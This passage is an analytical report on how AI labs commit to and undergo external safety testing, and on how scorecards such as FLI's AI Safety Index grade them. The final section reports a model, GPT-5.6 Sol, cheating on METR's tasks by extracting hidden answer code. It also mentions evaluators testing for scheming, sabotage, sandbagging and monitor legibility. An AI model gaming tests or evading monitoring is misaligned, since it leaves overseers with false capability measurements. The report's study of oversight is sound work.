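Brundage and colleagues propose several protections that would make this harder. Auditors would cover the whole company and set their own criteria, and standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A lab could also commit to the scope and evaluator before it finished training the model, when it knew less about the likely results. It would still know its own weak points, so the subjects it left out would deserve as much attention as those it included.

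Test results are still useful when a lab chooses tests it expects to pass. If a lab invites biology tests for this reason and its model passes, the public learns something useful about the model's biological risks. The invitation is not evidence about the model's other risks.

### Cheap talk can still coordinate

Cheap talk may also change what rivals do, even if it reveals nothing about the lab that makes the promise. In the earlier two-lab example, once the public penalty for refusing exceeds 1, each lab wants to test only if its rival does. A promise to test if the rival does might then be enough to move both labs from refusing to testing.

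But a lab that planned to refuse might say the same thing. It would get 2 minus the penalty if its rival tested and 0 if neither did, so it benefits from tricking its rival into testing when the penalty is below 2. When the penalty is above 2, it would rather its rival refused too, so it has no reason to lie. Cheap talk between labs is therefore most believable when the public already punishes laggards heavily.

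This matters for the race to the top because labs could coordinate on testing without any lab proving that it was careful. A promise like Altman's could help them do so even if he gave up nothing by making it, as long as testing followed.

The meaning of a promise can also change as more labs make it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* lists such shifts, especially under bad incentives, among the main difficulties with signals of good intent. In 2023, it was unusual for a lab to invite outsiders to test its model before release. When most large labs do it, the invitation alone no longer sets any of them apart, and a careful lab has to offer something the others would be reluctant to copy to stand out.

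### Signs that a commitment is costly

The best evidence that an evaluator is really free to publish would be a report that clearly hurt the lab, followed by the lab inviting the same evaluator back on terms at least as good. One favourable report is weak evidence, because a lab with a veto would also let it be published. In the separating example, even the careful lab has about a 65% chance of at least one damaging report in ten rounds of testing, so a long run of favourable reports about many models and several labs would suggest that the tests were too easy or the evaluators not entirely free.

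Outsiders can also look for what labs gave up, such as an announced launch date that a lab missed because evaluators needed more time or found a problem. Product changes are useful evidence too, as long as someone records what the evaluators asked for. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which of its outside reviewers' recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Readers can use such a record to judge whether the lab made only the easy changes.

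Rivals' reactions also help show whether a commitment is a costly signal. If several labs of similar size refuse a clause, ask for a weaker version, or accept it only after long negotiations, they probably expect it to be a burden. If every lab accepts it within days, either the reward for joining is very large or the clause requires very little of them. The contracts would help distinguish these two explanations, particularly the terms on scope, grounds for withholding a report, and how either side can end the arrangement.

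Finally, if a lab broke or weakened its commitment, the reaction would show how binding the commitment had been. Other labs would have reason to take their own promises seriously if recruits turned down offers, customers left or a regulator intervened, but they would learn that the promise was cheap talk if nothing happened.

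## How published scorecards rate labs' external testing

Few recruits or journalists will read a lab's contracts with its evaluators, so the penalty for weak external testing depends partly on whether someone compares the labs for them. Several published scorecards do this. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the companies' safety frameworks, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman built the comparison site AI Lab Watch. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers disclose rather than how safe they are.

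### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth and latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

External testing comes mainly under risk assessment, where FLI looks at tests that companies have carried out and not at what they have promised. Half of that domain's six indicators concern outsiders:

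- **Independent review of safety evaluations:** whether outside experts check the company's own tests and how it interprets the results.
- **Pre-deployment external safety testing:** whether unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to a model before release. FLI considers who the evaluators are, whether they control their methods and access, and whether they can publish.
- **Bug bounties:** whether the company rewards outsiders who find ways to make its models misbehave.

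FLI's staff collect evidence from system cards, research papers and news reports. They also send each company a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. Its questions cover who tested the company's best model before release, what ties those evaluators had to the company, how deep their access was, how long it lasted and what they could publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, in xAI's case for the first time since the first edition.

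The evidence then goes to a panel of seven outside experts, mostly academics, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Each expert grades every company from A to F, but only in the domains that match their expertise. Under FLI's guidance for risk assessment, grades depend partly on outside scrutiny. An A requires independent review, a C allows for "little external input" and a D means no external review.

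To get an overall grade, FLI converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and steps of about 0.3 for a plus or minus. It averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores. The published letter appears to be the highest grade whose value the company's overall score reaches. Anthropic's score of 2.66 earned a C+ because a B- requires 2.7.

External testing has little effect on the overall grade. FLI lets the experts decide how much each indicator counts, but suppose they all weighted the six risk assessment indicators equally. A company that went from an F to an A on pre-deployment testing would gain 0.67 points in the risk assessment domain and only 0.11 overall, about a third of the distance from a C to a C+. If it made the same improvement on all three indicators that involve outsiders, it would gain 0.33 overall, about the full distance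 from a C to a C+.

### The grades since 2024

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of its scorecard. The grades cited here for the first edition, from late 2024, come from a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, that quotes IEEE Spectrum's report. The post gives exact letter grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment only, Summer 2025 to Summer 2026 |
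|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C | C to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- | C | C | C- to C+ |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | D to D+ |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | D | F | F to D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F | D | D- | F to F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F | F to F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- | Not graded, then F |
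| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F | Not graded, then F |

The experts have criticised labs' external testing in each of the last three editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. In the Summer 2025 edition, one expert had very low confidence that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time, and wrote that "minimal overall investment in external 3rd party evaluations" lowered it further. The Winter 2025 edition listed independent oversight among the basic requirements that companies still failed to meet.

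By Summer 2026, FLI ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wide range of outside testers. But FLI's experts found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its own evaluations. They also worried that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their evaluators, and that other companies disclosed little about their evaluators' independence or freedom to publish.

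A lab's overall grade and its risk assessment grade can move in opposite directions. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C overall in the same edition that ranked it first for risk assessment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh, yet xAI's risk assessment grade had risen from an F to a D- since the previous summer. The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to how a lab handles external testing.

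### What the experts saw in 2026

Even the risk assessment grade is a poor measure of external testing, because half its indicators concern a company's own tests. The evidence FLI gave the experts is more useful. For the four leading companies, it covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
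|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | UK AISI | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and five others |
| Deepest access reported | Pre-release versions, with the model's full written reasoning | A version not trained to refuse, without filters | Safety filters off | A version not trained to refuse, without filters |
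| Longest access | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Publication of pre-release findings | By evaluators after company review, or in Anthropic's summary | By evaluators with approval, by OpenAI, or not at all | In Google DeepMind's own summary | Not stated |
| Tests finished before wide internal use | Not stated | No | Not stated | Yes |

Meta got a D+ for risk assessment and Anthropic a C+, but these grades probably put the two labs in the wrong order on external testing. Meta named eight outside organisations and finished its external tests before its staff used the model widely, while Anthropic named one organisation and did not answer the question about timing. The gap in grades may still be fair, since Meta left out tests for manipulation and some of the eight organisations helped to design its biology work rather than testing the model independently.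 One expert also credited Anthropic with strong tests of its own for scheming and automated research.

Outside these four, FLI found very little evidence of external testing. Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned no external tests before release, and FLI found no public mention of any by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Z.ai and these three companies all got an F, so the grades don't distinguish between admitting to no external testing and not mentioning it.

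### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI mostly rates what labs have written down. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what 12 companies commit to in the safety frameworks they published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries and grouped into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI gives a company 0% on a criterion that its framework does not mention and 100% if it has implemented the measure in an exemplary way. One criterion is whether the company tests with third parties. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak".

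The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) includes a scoring sheet, which follows SaferAI's structure, that grades companies on their use of third parties to find risks. It gives roughly equal weight to whether a company uses outsiders with the right expertise, whether it gives them enough resources, time and access, and whether it commits to not interfering with their findings. Four of the five companies scored 0% on all three. The fifth scored 10% for resources, time and access, and so 3% for third parties overall. No company got credit for committing not to interfere, although evaluators' freedom to publish depends heavily on such a commitment.

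These criteria are close to the terms that make a testing commitment demanding, so SaferAI's detailed scores are more useful than its totals for judging such commitments. However, a lab that tests its models without promising to can still score badly. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google DeepMind scored low despite doing some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments.

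SaferAI has also changed its scale. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced an earlier version of the ratings, graded companies out of five and called scores above four strong. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than in SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, but part of that drop may be due to the new method.

### AI Lab Watch and the Seoul commitments

AI Lab Watch assessed in technical detail what leading labs were doing to prevent catastrophes. Stein-Perlman also ran AI Safety Claims, a companion site on what companies claim about the safety of their models. FLI published its latest index in July 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings the same month. By then, AI Lab Watch had not changed since 15 September 2025, and AI Safety Claims had not changed since 1 September 2025. FLI's staff still use AI Lab Watch's list of labs' safety research and add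 newer papers themselves. AI Lab Watch predates all of the models in the table above, so for external testing it is now a historical record.

The Seoul commitments are harder to score because signatories promised several different things. Stelling and colleagues cover the promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies side by side, including what they say about external oversight, but doesn't grade them. FLI includes the Seoul commitments among its information-sharing indicators, which gives some credit to companies that have done little else. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no safety framework, but FLI reports that they also gained some credit in the safety frameworks domain for signing relevant commitments. One of FLI's experts called those commitments "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba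 Cloud gained a little more credit for their dedicated safety teams.

FLI's evidence on pre-deployment testing is a better guide than any of these checks to whether a company kept the external red-teaming promise it made at Seoul.

### Anthropic in two scorecards

Anthropic ranked first in SaferAI's 2025 ratings and in every edition of FLI's index, though its scores were low. The two organisations used different evidence.

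In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, no company scored more than 3% for involving third parties in identifying risks, so Anthropic's lead must have come from other parts of its framework. Any tests by UK AISI would have added little to its score unless the framework described them.

FLI's experts, by contrast, had details of what UK AISI did with Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Before the model's release, the institute examined its hacking ability and looked for signs of misalignment. It could read the model's reasoning and could publish after Anthropic's review. The experts gave Anthropic only a C+ for risk assessment, and their comments included the phrase "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

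In the safety frameworks domain, however, FLI praised Anthropic for its commitments to third-party audits, and the experts gave it a B-. Much of this credit was for promises, since Anthropic had said in February that its policy did not yet require an outside review for any of its models. A company can earn credit in one domain for promising external review and lose credit in another because none has taken place, and the overall grade averages the two.

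### Relying on what companies disclose

FLI acknowledges that it often cannot tell bad practice from poor disclosure. It has to assume that companies' official statements are true, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". To reduce the problem, it chooses indicators where the available evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. It also explains Chinese regulation to the experts, because Chinese companies tend to follow official standards rather than publish voluntary commitments.

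The survey helps, but honest answers can count against a company. FLI criticised OpenAI because external testers finished their work only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely. The experts could make that criticism because OpenAI had answered the question, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind had left it blank. FLI partly makes up for this by counting survey participation as one of its indicators. In FLI's announcement of the Winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called it "a win for transparency" that five leading companies had taken part for the first time.

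FLI also made some mistakes in summarising its evidence. Its 2026 report describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose whether external tests came before internal use, although the evidence includes Meta's answer to the same question. FLI praises Meta for bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but the programme in its evidence is limited to privacy and security. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the results table and a C+ in the text beside it. These errors don't change the broad picture, but they are a good reason to check the evidence before relying on a summary.

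### Small panels and changing methods

The panel had only seven experts, and fewer may have graded any given domain. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed. One expert can change a company's overall grade when its score is close to a boundary. Even if all seven had graded risk assessment, one of them grading OpenAI a full letter higher in that domain would have raised its overall score from 2.28 to about 2.30, enough for a C+.

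*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests making such grades more reliable through a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop, and can then change their grades. FLI averages its experts' separate grades and describes no such discussion. It accepts that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgments and that letting them choose the weights makes the results less consistent. But choosing the weights also lets an expert give a very important failure the weight it deserves, which a fixed formula might not.

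Scores are also hard to compare over time. FLI keeps most indicators the same from one edition to the next, but in 2026 it added two to the current harms domain, on major safety incidents and on military use. A company could lose marks there without changing its external testing. FLI also changed its survey questions on outside evaluators, asking for the first time about each evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the company. This improved the evidence but made it less comparable with earlier editions. The panel also changed slightly when Robert Trager of Oxford joined.

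### Who is doing the rating

FLI grades Elon Musk's company xAI, and Musk was an early supporter of FLI, according to The American Bazaar. There is no sign that his support helped xAI, which got an F in 2026. A smaller potential conflict involves panel member David Krueger, who was a founding research director at UK AISI, whose tests count in favour of the labs that allow them. FLI says it chose panel members without conflicts of interest.

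FLI's own policy views may matter more. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Another covers the company's position on AI safety laws. A lab could give evaluators excellent access and still lose marks on both. Both are in the information-sharing domain, so they should not affect the risk assessment grade, but they do affect the overall grade.

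Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said of the first edition that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody". Chow reports in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Campos gave a similar reason for SaferAI's ratings, which was to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. Campos also told Semafor that companies initially "weren't even writing down their plans". This helps explain why SaferAI began with documents, since outsiders can't hold a company to an unwritten plan.

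### Access and publication rights

In its survey, FLI asks companies how much access they give external evaluators and for how long, the two terms that matter most for external testing. The options for level of access resemble those that Charnock and colleagues proposed, ranging from an ordinary connection with the usual filters to the ability to read and change a model's internal states. None of the companies that answered reported giving evaluators more access than a version of the model without safety training or filters. The longest access at OpenAI and Google DeepMind was two to three weeks, less than the EU code's 20 business days.

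However, FLI asks only for the deepest and longest access that a company gave to anyone. A lab could let one evaluator work for three weeks, give five others three days each, and truthfully report three weeks. The longest answer option is "more than five weeks", so the six-week and four-month assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 would get the same answer. None of the options for access covers talking to staff or reading internal documents.

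The question about publication has a similar problem, because companies can tick several answers. OpenAI ticked five, ranging from letting evaluators publish without approval to keeping findings internal. It added a note that the first applies only to tests of the released model, which almost any customer could run. Without that note, OpenAI would have seemed to give evaluators a generous right to publish. FLI prints such notes in full, but a letter grade cannot convey them.

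FLI could fix much of this by asking labs about each evaluator separately and sending the same questions to the evaluators. Readers could then see any differences between a lab's answers and its evaluator's, which neither a system card nor a grade can show.

An Illinois act may also give raters better evidence. The act, which FLI describes in its report, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and will check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. Raters could then compare what a lab promised with the auditor's account of what it did. But they would learn little about external testing from the audit if the lab's framework promised very little of it.

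## Whether being rated changes what labs do

A low grade gives a lab a reason to improve its external testing only if someone, such as a customer, recruit or regulator, acts on the grade. Studies of how restaurants, factories and law schools respond to ratings help show when a grade changes behaviour rather than only the score.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the results. From January 1998, a score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

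In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie analysed inspections and quarterly sales for 13,544 restaurants between 1996 and 1998. Compulsory hygiene grade cards raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Inspectors gave every restaurant a card, so this estimate has no ungraded comparison group. The sales figures are stronger evidence, because inspectors visited at random times and restaurants still waiting for a card could be used for comparison. Before the cards, a restaurant's sales did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, sales rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by 1% at C-grade ones.

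Some cities in the county adopted the rule later, and until then their restaurants received cards but did not have to display them. Their scores rose almost as much, by 3.25 points, perhaps because owners expected the rule to reach them soon. But A-grade restaurants in these cities had no clear sales advantage over the others. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers took a missing card to mean that inspectors had not visited yet. Labs can benefit from the same confusion when people take a missing outside report to mean that a model has not been tested yet.

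The grades may also have made inspectors more lenient. Once the cards were in use, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably ignoring small violations to help restaurants get an A. To find out whether kitchens were actually cleaner, they looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness and estimated that the cards had cut such admissions by 20%.

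That estimate became very influential, but it did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before grading began. Illness was already falling from that peak when grading started. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

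In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was clear only in comparison with central and northern California, and was not significant compared with the rest of the south. In the title of their response, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) asked whether grading in Los Angeles could have immediately cut illness by 20% across all of Southern California. Neither they nor Ashwood had re-examined the findings on scores and sales. There is therefore good evidence that the grades affected where people ate, but much weaker evidence that they made the food safer.

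### Environmental ratings

KLD Research & Analytics rated companies' social and environmental records, mainly for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible businesses. It expanded its coverage in the early 2000s, which let researchers study how companies responded when they were first rated. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. They found that newly rated companies with poor ratings cut their toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies did.

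Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, asked whether it also matters how many of a company's competitors have ratings. KLD had expanded its ratings to cover America's 1,000 largest public companies in 2001 and the next 2,000 in 2003. It chose them by size, not by how much they polluted, so companies already planning to improve could not volunteer for a rating. Sharkey and Bromley followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004, using the emissions reports that US law requires.

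A company's emissions were about 6.6% lower for each percentage-point increase in the share of its competitors that KLD rated. At that rate, a ten-point increase would cut emissions by about half, which is hard to believe, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

As KLD rated more of their competitors, companies with good or neutral ratings cut emissions in all kinds of industries. Poorly rated companies did so only where competition was strong or regulation was heavy, and unrated companies did so only where regulation was heavy. Sharkey and Bromley treat these differences as preliminary because they could not assign ratings or regulation at random.

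Many of the improvements were cheap, and some saved money, which helped. One electronics company reduced its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18.

Good ratings can also backfire. BYU Marriott (2022), a business school, described two of its professors' study of 379 companies in the 1990s, when such ratings were new. Companies that got high marks for philanthropy then cut their charitable giving by 25%. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), the researchers' post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, called the result contrary to expectations. Their explanation is that a company may not welcome praise for something society does not value. A lab whose investors mainly want faster releases might likewise not welcome a high grade for caution.

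### Whether AI labs face the same pressure

Restaurant customers see the hygiene grade at the door as they decide where to eat. Someone choosing a chatbot would have to look up an AI safety grade, and few people are likely to. Large business customers and job candidates have more reason to look.

Sharkey and Bromley recount that law schools at first objected to the rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. But prospective students and employers used the rankings to compare schools, so the schools put effort into activities that would raise their rank, even when the benefit to students was unclear. If AI researchers relied on scorecards in the same way, labs would probably respond to the kind of pressure Amodei's theory depends on, but they might also concentrate on whatever raised their grades.

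AI labs compete fiercely and face increasing regulation, two of the conditions under which poorly rated polluters responded to their ratings. But the easiest improvements in external testing are often cosmetic. A factory that fixes a leak pollutes less even if it only wants a better rating, whereas a lab may get a better disclosure grade by adding its evaluators' names to a system card without giving them any more time or access.

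### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored AI developers out of 100 to encourage them to share more about how they build and release their models. Its 100 indicators ranged from training data to the effects of a model on society. Average scores rose sharply in the second edition and fell again in the third, but the method also changed each time.

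| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Where the information came from | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public material collected by the researchers, with a chance for companies to object | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies, which could include new disclosures | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers collected information on the other six | New set of 100 |

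The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is good evidence that AI companies can respond to a rating. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies in the 2024 edition disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company that was also in the first edition disclosed something new, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports.

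*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* concludes that the index, together with other interventions, was driving improvements. The researchers' requests for information clearly produced some of the new disclosures. The effect of the low 2023 scores is less certain, because companies might have answered the same requests without having been graded first. The researchers contacted 19 developers and received reports from only 14, so the average score leaves out those that didn't want to take part.

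The fall in 2025 is difficult to interpret too. The third edition had new indicators, such as more detailed ones on how companies acquired their data, and included xAI and Chinese companies for the first time. But the newcomers can't explain the whole fall, because six companies scored lower than the year before. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Some of these losses may be due to the new indicators.

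There is clearer evidence that some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral sent the researchers reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect less effort to answer.

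Rankings within each edition are less sensitive to these changes because the researchers used the same indicators for every company each year. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two in 2025. AI21 Labs, which had been well below average, rose from 25 points to 66. Any pressure from the index may therefore have helped AI21 Labs improve, but it did not keep Meta and OpenAI at the top.

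Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, a rating would push labs to do only enough to avoid embarrassment.

IBM scored 95, so a much higher score was possible. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. But these three companies may also have less to lose by disclosing it, so their scores don't show that customers made them more open.

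### When a better score doesn't mean better testing

Leslie warned that if American health insurance plans were graded the way Los Angeles graded restaurants, insurers might pursue the best grade even if the criteria were poor (Stanford GSB, 2005).

The 2025 Transparency Index has one indicator for whether a developer discloses which outside organisations evaluated a model before release, and another for whether it discloses whom it contracted to evaluate risks. Neither definition mentions how long the evaluators had, what they could see or whether they could publish their findings. A lab could apparently score as well for naming an evaluator who had two days with a model as for naming one who had four months. It could also give its existing evaluators much deeper access without gaining a point.

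The disclosures of 2024 also had little to do with testing. They mostly concerned the human labour behind training data, computing power and the rules for using models. They show that companies will publish more when someone grades them on it, but not that they will let outsiders examine more.

Labs' responses to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are similarly hard to interpret. The institute gives credit for answering its survey, so a company can improve its score without changing its testing. But xAI stopped answering in 2026 after two D grades in a row, so a low grade may also lead a company to disclose less.

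OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved their grades for risk assessment between summer 2025 and summer 2026. That could mean outsiders tested their models more thoroughly, but the institute also asked more detailed questions in 2026, and the experts judged newer models. Even if testing improved, the labs may have been responding to governments, rivals or their own accidents rather than to their grades.

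### What before-and-after evidence would settle it

The most useful record would list every outside evaluation of every major model, including how many days the evaluators had, how much access they got and whether they could publish their findings. Researchers could then compare how labs changed after a low grade with how ungraded labs changed over the same period.

Suppose a lab gave evaluators 5 days with its models before it got a D and 15 days afterwards. If ungraded labs went from 5 days to 12 over the same period, the grade would account for about 3 of the 10 extra days. It might account for more if the ungraded labs had also improved because they expected to be graded soon, as Sharkey and Bromley think some unrated companies may have done. Researchers should also repeat the comparison using dates when no scorecard appeared. If they found the same improvement, something other than the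 grade was probably responsible, as Ho and colleagues argued about Los Angeles.

The Safety Index has created small opportunities for such a study by adding companies over time. It first graded Alibaba Cloud in late 2025 and Mistral in 2026, and researchers could follow both from before they were graded. But two companies are far too few for the statistical methods that worked with hundreds of polluters. The institute may also have added them because they were becoming more important, which could itself affect their testing.

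Because there are so few labs, internal documents would probably be more informative than statistics. Minutes showing that managers discussed a grade and then approved longer evaluations would be strong evidence that the grade influenced them, especially if the evaluators confirmed that their terms had changed. A public statement from the lab would be weaker evidence, because the lab could credit a scorecard for something it had already planned.

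Looking at what a scorecard leaves out would also help. The Safety Index covers only the longest access a lab gives any evaluator, so a lab could look better by giving just one evaluator more time. If it gave all its evaluators more time, including those whose access didn't affect its grade, it would probably be trying to improve its testing and not just its score.

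## Which labs adopted external testing, and how deep it went

By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all let outsiders test models before release and given METR access to their most capable internal models. They differed more in how much they let evaluators see, and most in what they let them publish. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had taken smaller steps, and there was no public sign that the leading Chinese developers had invited outside testers.

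### What the labs' policies promised

METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies. METR found accountability provisions in all 12, but it counted internal measures, such as reporting to the board, and gave no separate figure for outside assessment. In the passages METR quotes on accountability and policy updates, five companies' policies mention outside assessment in some form.

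| Company | What outsiders would do | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2 of its policy) | Review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | "On approximately an annual basis" |
| OpenAI | Evaluate models and try to break their safeguards | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it; for evaluations, "when available and feasible" |
| G42 | Review the framework itself | Annually |
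| Meta | Contribute expertise to the risk assessment | "Where appropriate" |
| Magic, a coding start-up | Advise on tests and on changes to thresholds | "Potentially" for tests; "with input from" advisers for changes |

The passages from the other seven companies (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) mostly cover internal oversight and disclosure. Microsoft mentions "independent internal audit", which is part of Microsoft, and Cohere offers to support customers who want to run their own tests. METR quotes only extracts, so these companies may promise more elsewhere in their policies.

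Of the five, only OpenAI wrote that outsiders would independently evaluate its models, and OpenAI would decide when. Anthropic made a firmer commitment on timing, but its external review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a risk assessment on time without checking whether the assessment was right. Anthropic replaced this version of its policy in February 2026.

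The labs' policies don't reliably show how much external testing they did. For example, Google DeepMind had three outside groups test Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the passages METR quotes from the company's framework don't promise outside testing. California's Senate Bill 53 may make actual testing easier to track. It requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

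### The early record

The first entry in METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its evaluations, dates from March 2023 and covers both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In partnership with the developers, METR then published work on GPT-4o, o1-preview and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and on GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7, o3 and o4-mini in early 2025. The list does not support the idea that either lab followed the other into basic external testing.

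After that, the two labs used METR for different work. Between May 2025 and August 2026, METR listed evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, but no evaluations of Claude models. In the same period, it published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### OpenAI's tests before release

The best-documented recent case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, names five outside evaluators:

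- SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology and its ability to carry out biological research tasks.
- Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking ability, including on current commercial software and hardware.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and deliberate underperformance.
- METR assessed whether it could automate AI research.
- UK AISI tested hacking, willingness to sabotage safety research, and how easily a monitor could follow what the model was doing.

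Four private firms also spent more than a month trying to break the model's safeguards. They started on 3 June, so they were still testing when the first trusted organisations received the model.

OpenAI gave METR and SecureBio a "railfree" version of the model, which has no filters and hasn't learned to refuse dangerous requests. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. UK AISI could read the exact rules that the safety monitor applied, the monitor's reasoning, and the labels that OpenAI's filters assigned to each message, none of which an ordinary user could see. OpenAI called this "extensive grey box access", and it roughly matches the second of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. But it covered only the safeguards and did not include retraining the model or inspecting its internal states.

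OpenAI had already taken a similar approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. In its November 2025 account of external testing, it described outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, undermine oversight, plan laboratory work and hack. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to keep testers' data. It also asked the biology experts who probed the model to rate how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

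### What good access did not settle

Even with this access, METR could not get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main test finds the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

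METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure, and METR (2026) regarded neither as robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI abilities.

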